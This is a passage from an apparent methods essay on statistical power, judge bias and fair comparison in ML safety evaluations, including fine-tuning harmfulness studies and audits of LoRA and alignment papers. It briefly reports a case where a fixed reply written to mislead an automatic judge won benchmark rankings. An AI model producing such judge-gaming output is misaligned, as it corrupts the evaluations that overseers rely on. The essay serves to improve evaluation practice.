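| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed gain was well below what each test could reliably detect. Of the 57 comparisons, only 46% had a predicted power of 80% or more, and about 51% would have been statistically significant.

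These percentages are estimates. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used other published results to predict each comparison's likely gain and how often the two models would agree. Their predictions of the gains were only moderately accurate. They also considered only differences between particular trained models, so accounting for variation between training runs would lower the power further.

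They found similar problems in studies that ask people to rate a model's text. In 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common number. Given the variation in most of the rating datasets they examined, 100 items and three raters can reliably detect only a difference of about a fifth of the rating scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Machine translation experiments had better statistical power, with a typical test of 2,000 sentences having about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation.

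### Five seeds in reinforcement learning

*How Many Random Seeds?* applies the same calculation to training runs. It compared two ways of adding exploratory noise to DDPG, using five runs of each on a simulated running robot. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations between runs of 1,341 and 990. Even with a gap of 1,382, Welch's test gave a *p*-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

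By the study's calculation, five runs per method would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs per method, the gap was 1,633 and the *p*-value was 0.0037.

Those miss rates are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The same method gives miss rates of about 68% and 31% for the usual two-sided test, which would need about 13 runs rather than 10. The difference used for planning also came from the same noisy pilot as the standard deviations. If the pilot had overestimated that difference, ten runs would have been too few.

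Like Henderson and colleagues, the study got a false positive when it split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five (*p* = 0.031). It measured how often this happens by repeatedly splitting a larger set of runs. With five runs in each group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, gave them about 10% of the time. Five runs are too few to resample usefully, and the study recommends at least 20 for a bootstrap.

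### Testing both methods on the same items

When both models answer the same prompts, much of the sampling error cancels. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by using only the prompts on which the models differ. In the earlier example, A alone gave a harmful answer on 21 prompts and B alone on 9, so the test statistic is

(21 − 9)² / (21 + 9) = 4.8

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 when the errors are independent. An exact version of the test, which is safer when the models differ on few prompts, gives 0.04. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed for 80% power from about 880 to about 480.

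Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that covers several sampled answers per question. If each model answers every question *K* times, the number of questions needed is

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A / *K* + σ²_B / *K*) / δ²

Here ω² is the same quantity as σ²ᵢₜₑₘ earlier, and the other two variances measure the noise in each model's answers. If ω² = 1/9 and the answers have no noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

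That recommendation depends on having almost no answer noise. With the answer variance Miller assumes in another example (1/6 for each model), one answer per question would raise the requirement to almost 3,900 questions. With the same variance, going from one to ten answers per question on a 198-question test lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but it isn't a good substitute for averaging many sampled answers to each question. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance of a question's score is then 1/4, the same as for one sampled answer. Averaging many sampled answers would reduce it towards 1/12.

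Pairing prompts doesn't remove run-to-run noise. With one run per method in the invented example, it lowers the total standard error only from 4.3 to 4.0 points. The next table shows what other designs achieve if the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.5 points, both methods answer the same prompts once per run, and the other noise is as in the previous section:

| Runs per method | Prompts | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Power for a 4-point difference |
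|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 17% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 36% |
| 8 | 300 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 80% |

With one run, using ten times as many prompts raises the power by only three percentage points. With eight runs, the number of prompts limits power more than the number of runs does, and about 1,000 prompts are enough. These figures assume that the researchers already have a good estimate of the noise. Three runs are too few to provide one, so their real power is lower.

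### Items that belong together

Test items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several versions of one harmful request. A model that handles one item in a group well will probably handle the others well too, so each extra item adds less information. If every group has *m* items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect:

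1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the 300 prompts in the invented example are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the per-prompt gap between A and B has a correlation of 0.3 within each group of rewordings. The design effect is then 3.7, so the 300 prompts give about as much information as 81 independent ones. The standard error of the paired comparison rises from 1.8 to 3.5 points, and the four-point gap is no longer significant.

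Miller calculated that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was only 10% larger.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on school-level maths problems made from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Programming tasks from the same software project had much less in common than maths problems from the same template. The standard deviation was 9.0 points for forty tasks from two projects, compared with 7.1 for forty tasks chosen at random.

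Correcting for groups afterwards works poorly when there are few of them. Qiu's 95% intervals, calculated by resampling whole groups, contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Collecting prompts from many sources, or estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same test, is better. Qiu measured the scores of single models. A comparison of two models may be less affected, because a template that is hard for both changes the gap between them less than it changes either score.

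### Small tests and the bell curve

Most of these calculations assume that scores from many repeats of a test would follow a bell curve. This is accurate for large tests but not for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

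The approximation is worst for rates close to zero, which are common in safety tests. If a model gives one harmful answer on 30 prompts, the usual interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *r* on *n* prompts, its ends are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For one harmful answer in 30, this gives 0.6% to 16.7%. A Bayesian interval that treats every rate as equally likely at the start is almost the same, at 0.8% to 16.7%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model. For two models on the same questions, or for grouped questions, they found that only Bayesian methods had the right coverage on small tests. Their main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same distribution that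 those methods assumed.

For B's 8% on 300 prompts, the choice of interval makes little difference. The usual interval is 4.9% to 11.1%, and the Wilson interval is 5.4% to 11.6%.

### Many comparisons in one paper

A paper that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a *p*-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less.

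The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting even one. Researchers sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its position divided by *m*. That result and all those before it count as significant.

Suppose the researchers compare A and B on six kinds of harm and get *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0083, so only the first is significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the fourth *p*-value is below its limit of 0.05 × 4/6 = 0.033, so the first four are significant.

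Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. With six comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold raises the number of prompts needed for each by about 54%, and dividing 300 prompts into six kinds leaves only 50 for each. Researchers can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one main comparison, such as the overall rate of harmful answers, before they see the results. They can still report the six kinds separately, as suggestions for later tests.

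### A non-significant gap doesn't mean equality

An experiment with low statistical power will usually find no significant difference between two methods even when a large one exists. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the methods perform equally well, though papers often say it does. For example, when Xu and colleagues first ran their 50-prompt refusal test, refusals fell by only 1.5 points after majority-vote training, but the result was also compatible with a fall of 11 points.

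Showing that two methods are about equally good requires an equivalence test. In a simple version described by Krishnamachari, the researchers choose a margin before seeing the results, which is the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap between the methods, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. Many statisticians use a 90% interval instead, which keeps the chance of a false claim of equivalence at 5%. If the claim is only that the new method is no worse, the interval just has to stay within the margin on the side where the new method does worse.

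Suppose method B trains twice as fast as method A, and its developers want to show that it is equally safe to within 2 points. If one model trained with each method is tested on 300 prompts and the two differ on 10% of them, the confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the observed gap. The test would therefore fail even if both models gave the same number of harmful answers. With about 2,600 prompts, the test would have an 80% chance of succeeding if the models were equally safe. To make the same claim about the methods rather than just these two models, the developers would need more than 30 runs of each because of run-to-run noise alone.

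### When repeated runs cost too much

Eight runs per method may be impossible for a large model. For smaller models, they are often more feasible than they seem, because tuning already takes many runs. In the invented example, the researchers gave each method 20 tuning trials, so eight final runs would add about 40% to the training compute. If they don't have enough compute for both, trying fewer settings and repeating the best one may be more informative.

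A pilot on a smaller model can help with planning, but the best settings and the amount of run-to-run noise don't reliably carry over to the large model. It is better to run the full comparison on the small model, with enough seeds to support a claim at that size, and then check the result with one or two runs on the large model. The paper can then report that method B beats method A on the small model and that the large-model result is consistent with this.

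Small pilots can also understate the noise. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, an experiment needs 17 runs per method, but a five-run pilot could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which would lead researchers to plan only seven. The paper recommends a pilot of at least 20 runs, but that would take more compute than many of the experiments it is meant to plan. Researchers can use less compute by skipping the larger pilot and planning for more noise than the small one found. If the standard deviation might be 3.5 points rather than 2.5, detecting a four-point difference takes 12 runs per method instead of about seven.

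Researchers can save runs by checking the results partway through, if they set the stopping rules in advance. Card and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually get one. Even two checks at the 0.05 threshold, one halfway through and one at the end, raise the false-positive rate to about 8%. A threshold of 0.025 at each check keeps it at 5% or below. In the invented example, the researchers could train each method four times, test, and do four more runs only if the first result isn't significant. If the true difference is four points, they would stop early about a third of the time.

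Researchers who can afford only one run of each method can limit their claim to the two trained models. Someone deciding which of the two to deploy doesn't need to know whether the training would work as well again. About 480 shared prompts would be enough to detect a four-point difference between the models, and prompts are far cheaper than training runs. The researchers could then conclude that this version of B gives fewer harmful answers than this version of A, but not that B is the better training method.

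## Comparing methods on safety and alignment measures

The calculations so far treat every count of harmful answers as correct. But in most safety experiments, a language model judges which answers are harmful, because people can't read thousands of them, and it may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Safety tests also often contain only a few hundred prompts, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in them, and a model can get a good score by refusing everything.

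### No failures in 300 prompts

Suppose B's model had given no harmful answers at all on the 300 test prompts. Its true rate could still be about 1%. If each answer is harmful with probability θ, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − θ)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model produces no failures on about 300 test prompts, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For other test sizes with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact formula. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

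A 1% rate can matter a great deal, because people who want a harmful answer will ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The bound is weaker if the prompts overlap. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model always treats rewordings alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

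Rare failures also make comparisons harder. If A gave five harmful answers on the same prompts and B gave none, the *p*-value from an exact test would be 0.06. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 prompts per method, compared with about 880 for the fall from 12% to 8%. Prompts that provoke more failures make a comparison more sensitive, but the resulting rates don't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

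### A gain that comes from the judge

Now suppose that A and B are equally safe, and that both models give harmful answers 8.2% of the time. A judge model reads the answers. It catches 90% of the harmful ones from either model, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless answers and only 1% of B's. The measured rate is

measured rate = θ*c* + (1 − θ)*f*

where θ is the true rate, *c* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake.

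| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers (%) | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Harmful answers caught (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged (%) | 5 | 1 |
| Measured rate (%) | 12.0 | 8.3 |

On 300 prompts, the judge would flag about 36 of A's answers and 25 of B's. That difference is almost equal to the gain in the invented example, even though A and B behave the same. Adding prompts and training runs would only make the estimate of this false gain more precise.

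A small difference in the false-flag rate has such a large effect because about 92% of the answers are harmless. About 14 of A's 36 flagged answers would be false flags, against 3 of B's 25. Someone who read all 61 flagged answers would find 22 harmful ones from each model. This check takes little time, but it can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

A judge that misses harmful answers can also create a false gain. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested common safety judges and found that changes such as a different answer style could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it misses, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. Suppose A and B both have a true harmful-answer rate of 12%, but the judge catches 90% of A's harmful answers and only 66% of B's because B writes in a different style. With no false flags, the measured rates are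 10.8% for A and 7.9% for B.

Judges seem to be least accurate on the answers that safety researchers care about most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from tests in which someone was attacking the model. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the attack, the kind of harm and the model that wrote the answer. Judges may be more accurate on ordinary prompts, but a judge whose accuracy depends on the model is poorly suited to comparing models.

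Fine-tuning can also produce answers unlike those a judge was trained on. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice science questions, whose correct answers are single letters. Some of these models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these letters unsafe, and so counted the models' lost ability to write a normal reply as harm.

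In an extreme case from 2024, reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues replied to every prompt with the same fixed text, written to mislead the judge. It had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and also did well on ArenaHard. ArenaHard's developers have since released a version with new prompts and newer judges, so the old result doesn't describe its current scores. Although these benchmarks measure general quality rather than safety, the case is still a good reason to read some of the winning answers.

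### Correcting for the judge's errors

Researchers who know how often the judge errs can work backwards to the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This gives (0.120 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%, for A, and also 8.2% for B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction in this form for failure rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

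Nobody knows *c* and *f* exactly, so researchers estimate them by having people label some of the answers. This adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate, which for harmful answers is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ ] / (*c* − *f*)²

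Here *p* is the measured rate on *n* test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. With 300 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error of A's corrected rate is 3.2 points. If people had instead labelled 200 of A's test answers, the rate estimated from those labels alone would have had a standard error of 1.9 points.

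The correction can therefore remove the bias and still be a poor use of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared using human labels to correct a judge's scores with using the same number of labels directly. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Even with unlimited judge scores, no judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the direct one. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct use of the labels.

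The correction is also unreliable when failures are rare. If *f* is 1% and the measured rate is 0.7%, the formula gives a negative rate. Researchers can replace that with zero, but the result depends almost entirely on whether *f* is really 1%.

A more serious limit is that error rates estimated from one set of labelled answers may not hold for every model. The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues allows the labelled answers to contain a different share of correct ones from the test, but it assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both. In the invented example, pooling the two models' answers might give a false-flag rate of 3%. Using that rate for both models would adjust A to 10.3% and B to 6.1%, increasing the false gap from 3.7 to 4.2 points.

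Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so the true accuracies were available. These are the results for one judge, Mistral Large:

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
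| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the error. The correction divides by *c* − *f*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so it magnified any mistake in the error rates. With separate error rates, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

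PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on test answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

The method chooses λ to reduce variance. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. On the biology questions, the method got the direction of the gap right but exaggerated its size threefold. Fiedler found it the most reliable of the methods tested, provided that people label answers from each model separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues are right that this kind of estimate becomes biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test. Labelling a random sample of each model's test answers avoids that problem.

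Fiedler recommends reporting *c* − *f* for each model and treating a clear difference between models as a warning. But the absence of a clear difference doesn't make the shared correction reliable. On maths questions, the difference wasn't statistically significant for either judge, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were almost exactly tied. The invented example would look even more reassuring, since *c* − *f* is 0.85 for A and 0.89 for B.

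When harmful answers are rare, researchers should therefore compare the two models' false-flag rates. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 1% rate with 80% power requires about 280 harmless answers from each model, which is roughly all the harmless answers in a 300-prompt test. For a test of that size, it is simpler to have people label every answer from both models without showing them which model wrote it.

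### Harmfulness after fine-tuning with five seeds

Even with a perfect judge, results would vary between training runs. This variation matters in a growing area of safety research on how training a chat model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They used LoRA on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which other researchers had already removed safety questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that the model fulfilled.

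In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A paper that ran two methods once each could therefore report a nine-point safety gain even if the methods were identical. This range is more than twice the gain in the invented example, although it is the widest among many groups of five runs, and some of it probably comes from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7.

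The main finding held despite the noise, with fine-tuning making the model more harmful on average for every combination of model and data. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one run could have found the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the questions from each dataset but trained the Llama model on answers it had written itself. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, and after one pass on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. So the new content in the original answers seems to cause most of the increase, rather than the training process itself.

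SORRY-Bench has 44 kinds of harm with ten requests each, so its results for single kinds are very imprecise. A model that fulfils none of the ten requests could still have a true fulfilment rate of 26%. The benchmark's score also doesn't measure how bad an answer is. Asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, while a Mistral model produced a list of crude insults. The judge counted both requests as fulfilled, but a separate toxicity classifier, which scores text from 0 to 1, gave the answers 0.04 and 0.90 respectively.

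### Comparing at matched capability

A method can also look safe because it has taught the model less. A lower learning rate usually preserves more of the original model, including its refusals. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated how much fine-tuning reduces safety, partly because they used low learning rates. If one method uses a low learning rate and another a high one, a difference in safety may reflect only how much each model learned.

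A model that refuses every prompt gives no harmful answers, but it is useless. Safety tests therefore need harmless prompts as well, ideally ones that look dangerous. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

To compare methods fairly, researchers measure harmfulness at the same level of capability. They choose a measure of capability, such as accuracy on the new task or the share of harmless requests that the model answers properly. They train models with each method at several settings and save several checkpoints. Then they plot harmfulness against capability for each method and compare the curves at a capability level they chose in advance.

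Suppose that, in the invented example, A's model answers 90% of harmless requests and B's answers only 80%. A stronger setting of A lowers its share to 80% and its harmful answers from 12% to 8.5%. When both models answer 80% of harmless requests, B's lead is half a point instead of four. If B's model matched A's original 90% without giving more harmful answers, its lead would still be four points. A paper can plot each method's harmful answers against the share of harmless requests it answers, across settings. If the two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the paper should show both curves instead of choosing one point.

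Vishnubhotla and colleagues came close to this design when they compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a 2024 method for preserving safety. SafeLoRA takes the difference in weights between a model's aligned and unaligned versions and treats it as the part of the model that matters for safety. After LoRA training, it projects a layer's update onto that part if the projection would change the update by more than a set amount.

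The researchers chose settings by accuracy on the fine-tuning task, as most practitioners would. For each model and task, they had two ranks, two choices of layers and five checkpoints, or 20 candidates per method. They kept the most accurate LoRA candidate. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate candidate and the least harmful one. Llama Guard scored the answers to 1,840 harmful prompts. Each cell below gives accuracy on the task, then the rate of harmful answers, in percent:

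| Model and task | Starting model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

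The first row shows why capability matters. The least harmful SafeLoRA model gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time, but it had lost five-sixths of LoRA's accuracy gain. SafeLoRA looks much better when judged by its most accurate model, which more than halved LoRA's harmful answers while losing less than one point of accuracy. On science with the same Llama model, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was less accurate and more harmful than LoRA.

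Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that SafeLoRA improves safety on Llama models but consistently lowers capability. In two of their eight Llama comparisons, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was more harmful than the most accurate LoRA model, and in another the two were equally accurate. The harmfulness scores for the least harmful models are slightly too low, because the researchers selected those models using the same scores they reported.

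Choosing each method's most accurate checkpoint doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. On science with Llama 8B, the two chosen models were still four points apart. A strict match would need a LoRA checkpoint with about 70% accuracy, which might be safer or less safe than the final one, because harmfulness in these experiments often rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell.

Matching methods on the new task isn't sufficient if a model can no longer write normal answers. On the multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen 4B models trained with LoRA and SafeLoRA had similar accuracy (86.9% and 85.9%), but their measured rates of harmful answers were 48.7% and 5.8%. At least part of this difference probably comes from Llama Guard flagging single-letter replies, which SafeLoRA made less common. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether answers to safety prompts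 are coherent as well as safe. They measured coherence using perplexity under a small language model.

The result can also depend on the prompts and on what counts as safe. After training on maths, Llama 8B was safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. As a 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge counted more requests as fulfilled. These trends could both be right, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous help. Researchers who name their main comparison in advance should therefore also specify the prompts and the definition of harm.

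### How much the noise matters

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue that noise enters at every stage of a safety evaluation. They examine four stages: choosing the prompts, searching for attacks that break the model, generating its answers and judging them. In the 2026 conference version, they say this noise can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

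Much of their argument concerns the small size of the datasets. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 prompts, an exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 60%. That interval doesn't account for errors by the judge, and two judges can disagree about the same answer.

Their guidelines call for larger datasets and for less noise and bias at each stage. A comparison of two training methods, A and B, needs identical test settings. It also needs equal effort from the attacker, which is easy to overlook. If B's developers spend a day attacking the model trained with A and an hour attacking their own, B will look safer even if it isn't.

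Tests of safeguards meant to survive later fine-tuning have a similar weakness. Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that small changes in the evaluation could make a safeguard look much more durable than it was.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Strong attacks take a lot of compute, so larger datasets would slow research and shut out academic groups with small budgets. A small dataset is enough if the effect is large, and choosing its prompts carefully can make it more informative. Safety may also be too open-ended for a fully objective measure. Researchers have kept finding new attacks and defences despite the flawed tests.

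Small tests can detect large effects, so they are a sensible way to screen new ideas. Detecting a fall in attack success from 50% to 10%, for example, takes only about 17 prompts per method. But a test of that size can't rank two defences with attack success rates of 12% and 8%. Continued progress doesn't show that small tests are enough, because researchers can find good new methods while still misjudging which of two similar ones is safer.

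## How common these problems are in published papers

Evidence about how often published gains are unreliable comes from audits, re-analyses and re-runs. An audit counts how many papers report practices such as tuning the baseline or giving error bars. A re-analysis compares a paper's numbers with those published elsewhere, as Chandak and colleagues did for the starting scores in seven RLVR papers. A re-run trains or tests the methods again under fairer conditions and checks whether the gain remains.

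An audit shows how often readers lack the information to rule out a false gain, not how often gains are false. Suppose the paper on method B in the invented example doesn't mention seeds. An audit would count it among the papers with no repeated runs, but the researchers may have trained B five times, got about the same result each time and reported only one. Even if they trained it once, B could still be better than A. Conversely, a paper can report its seeds, error bars and search over learning rates, and its gain may still come from a search range that didn't suit the baseline.

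A re-analysis can show that two published figures conflict, but it can't always show which is right. Only a re-run tests the reported gain directly. Re-runs take the most compute, so they cover the fewest papers.

### Sixty-four LoRA papers

The audit most relevant to fine-tuning comes from Lee and colleagues, who published it with their re-run of ten LoRA methods. They collected 64 papers on LoRA variants: 54 from major AI conferences and journals over about three years, six preprints with more than 40 citations, and four preprints from the previous six months. They included only papers that aimed to improve fine-tuning, either by raising accuracy with the same number of trained parameters or by reaching similar accuracy with fewer, and left out papers with other goals, such as compressing a model. Each paper also had to use plain LoRA as a baseline and include experiments on a text-generating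 language model.

They then checked whether each paper had tuned plain LoRA, and not only its own method. A learning rate or batch size counted as tuned if the paper tried at least three values for plain LoRA, on at least one combination of model and task. For the rank, two values were enough. Their list of papers gives these totals:

| Setting | Values required for plain LoRA | Papers that met the requirement (of 64) |
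|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 | 18 |
| Batch size | 3 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 40 |
| All three | as above | 1 |

The other 46 papers (72%) used what Lee and colleagues call a fixed learning rate. That label is slightly too strong for the MiLoRA and LoRA-GA papers, which each tried two set-ups, one short of the three needed to count as tuning. Tuning doesn't seem to be getting more common. Of the 28 papers dated 2024 or earlier, 8 (29%) tuned the learning rate, compared with 10 of the 36 (28%) from 2025 and 2026.

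Three values is a lenient minimum, so some of the 18 papers may still have missed plain LoRA's best rate. Many reported only their best result, so readers can't tell whether the search range included the best setting for each method. But the audit may have missed some tuning. Lee and colleagues found that some papers described their set-up incompletely, and that others had added tuning experiments to an appendix after publication. They also counted a paper as untuned if it had searched only on a smaller model of a different type.

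Lee and colleagues' list of 64 papers also includes the ones on BoFT and HRA, which they name as examples of papers they excluded. Removing these two would leave 44 untuned papers out of 62, or 71%, so the inconsistency hardly matters.

The re-run makes the audit more convincing. Eight of the nine variants that Lee and colleagues re-ran came from papers that hadn't tuned plain LoRA's learning rate, and most of those variants' advantages disappeared once every method had its own best rate. Other gains on the list would therefore probably shrink too. But this doesn't show how many of the remaining 55 would, and some might hold up. The LoRA-One paper, for example, is one of the 18 that tuned the learning rate.

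Comparing methods at a fixed, untuned learning rate can also make a new method look worse than plain LoRA. PiSSA, for example, looked worse on Gemma at a learning rate of 0.0011. A paper with such a result would probably not be published as a new method, so published papers are more likely to be ones where the fixed rate happened to suit the new method.

### Ten alignment papers

A small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives some idea of reporting practices in alignment research. Navaie preregistered a plan to randomly sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people code each one. The pilot covers ten papers, and Navaie coded all of them alone. Four were on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Three were on safety evaluation or red-teaming, where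 testers try to make a model misbehave. Two were on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and one was on robustness.

Each paper got a yes or no on five markers:

| Marker | Papers (of 10) | 95% Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8 to 68.7 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0 to 27.8 |
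| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6 to 98.2 |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4 |

The high score for stated uncertainty is to the field's credit, but a paper needed only a substantive discussion of limitations to get a yes, even if it trained each method once and gave no error bars. Navaie makes a similar point using a separate audit of eight alignment papers, in which structured, quantified accounts of uncertainty scored near zero.

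Navaie puts most weight on the finding that none of the ten papers met the marker for independent verification, and argues that even the upper limit of 27.8% shows that such verification can't be common. That conclusion is reasonable for papers at the time they appear. However, the marker required a paper to cite an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its own central claim, and other groups can rarely replicate a result before it is published. A search for later replications of the same ten papers would be a fairer test of whether the field checks its results.

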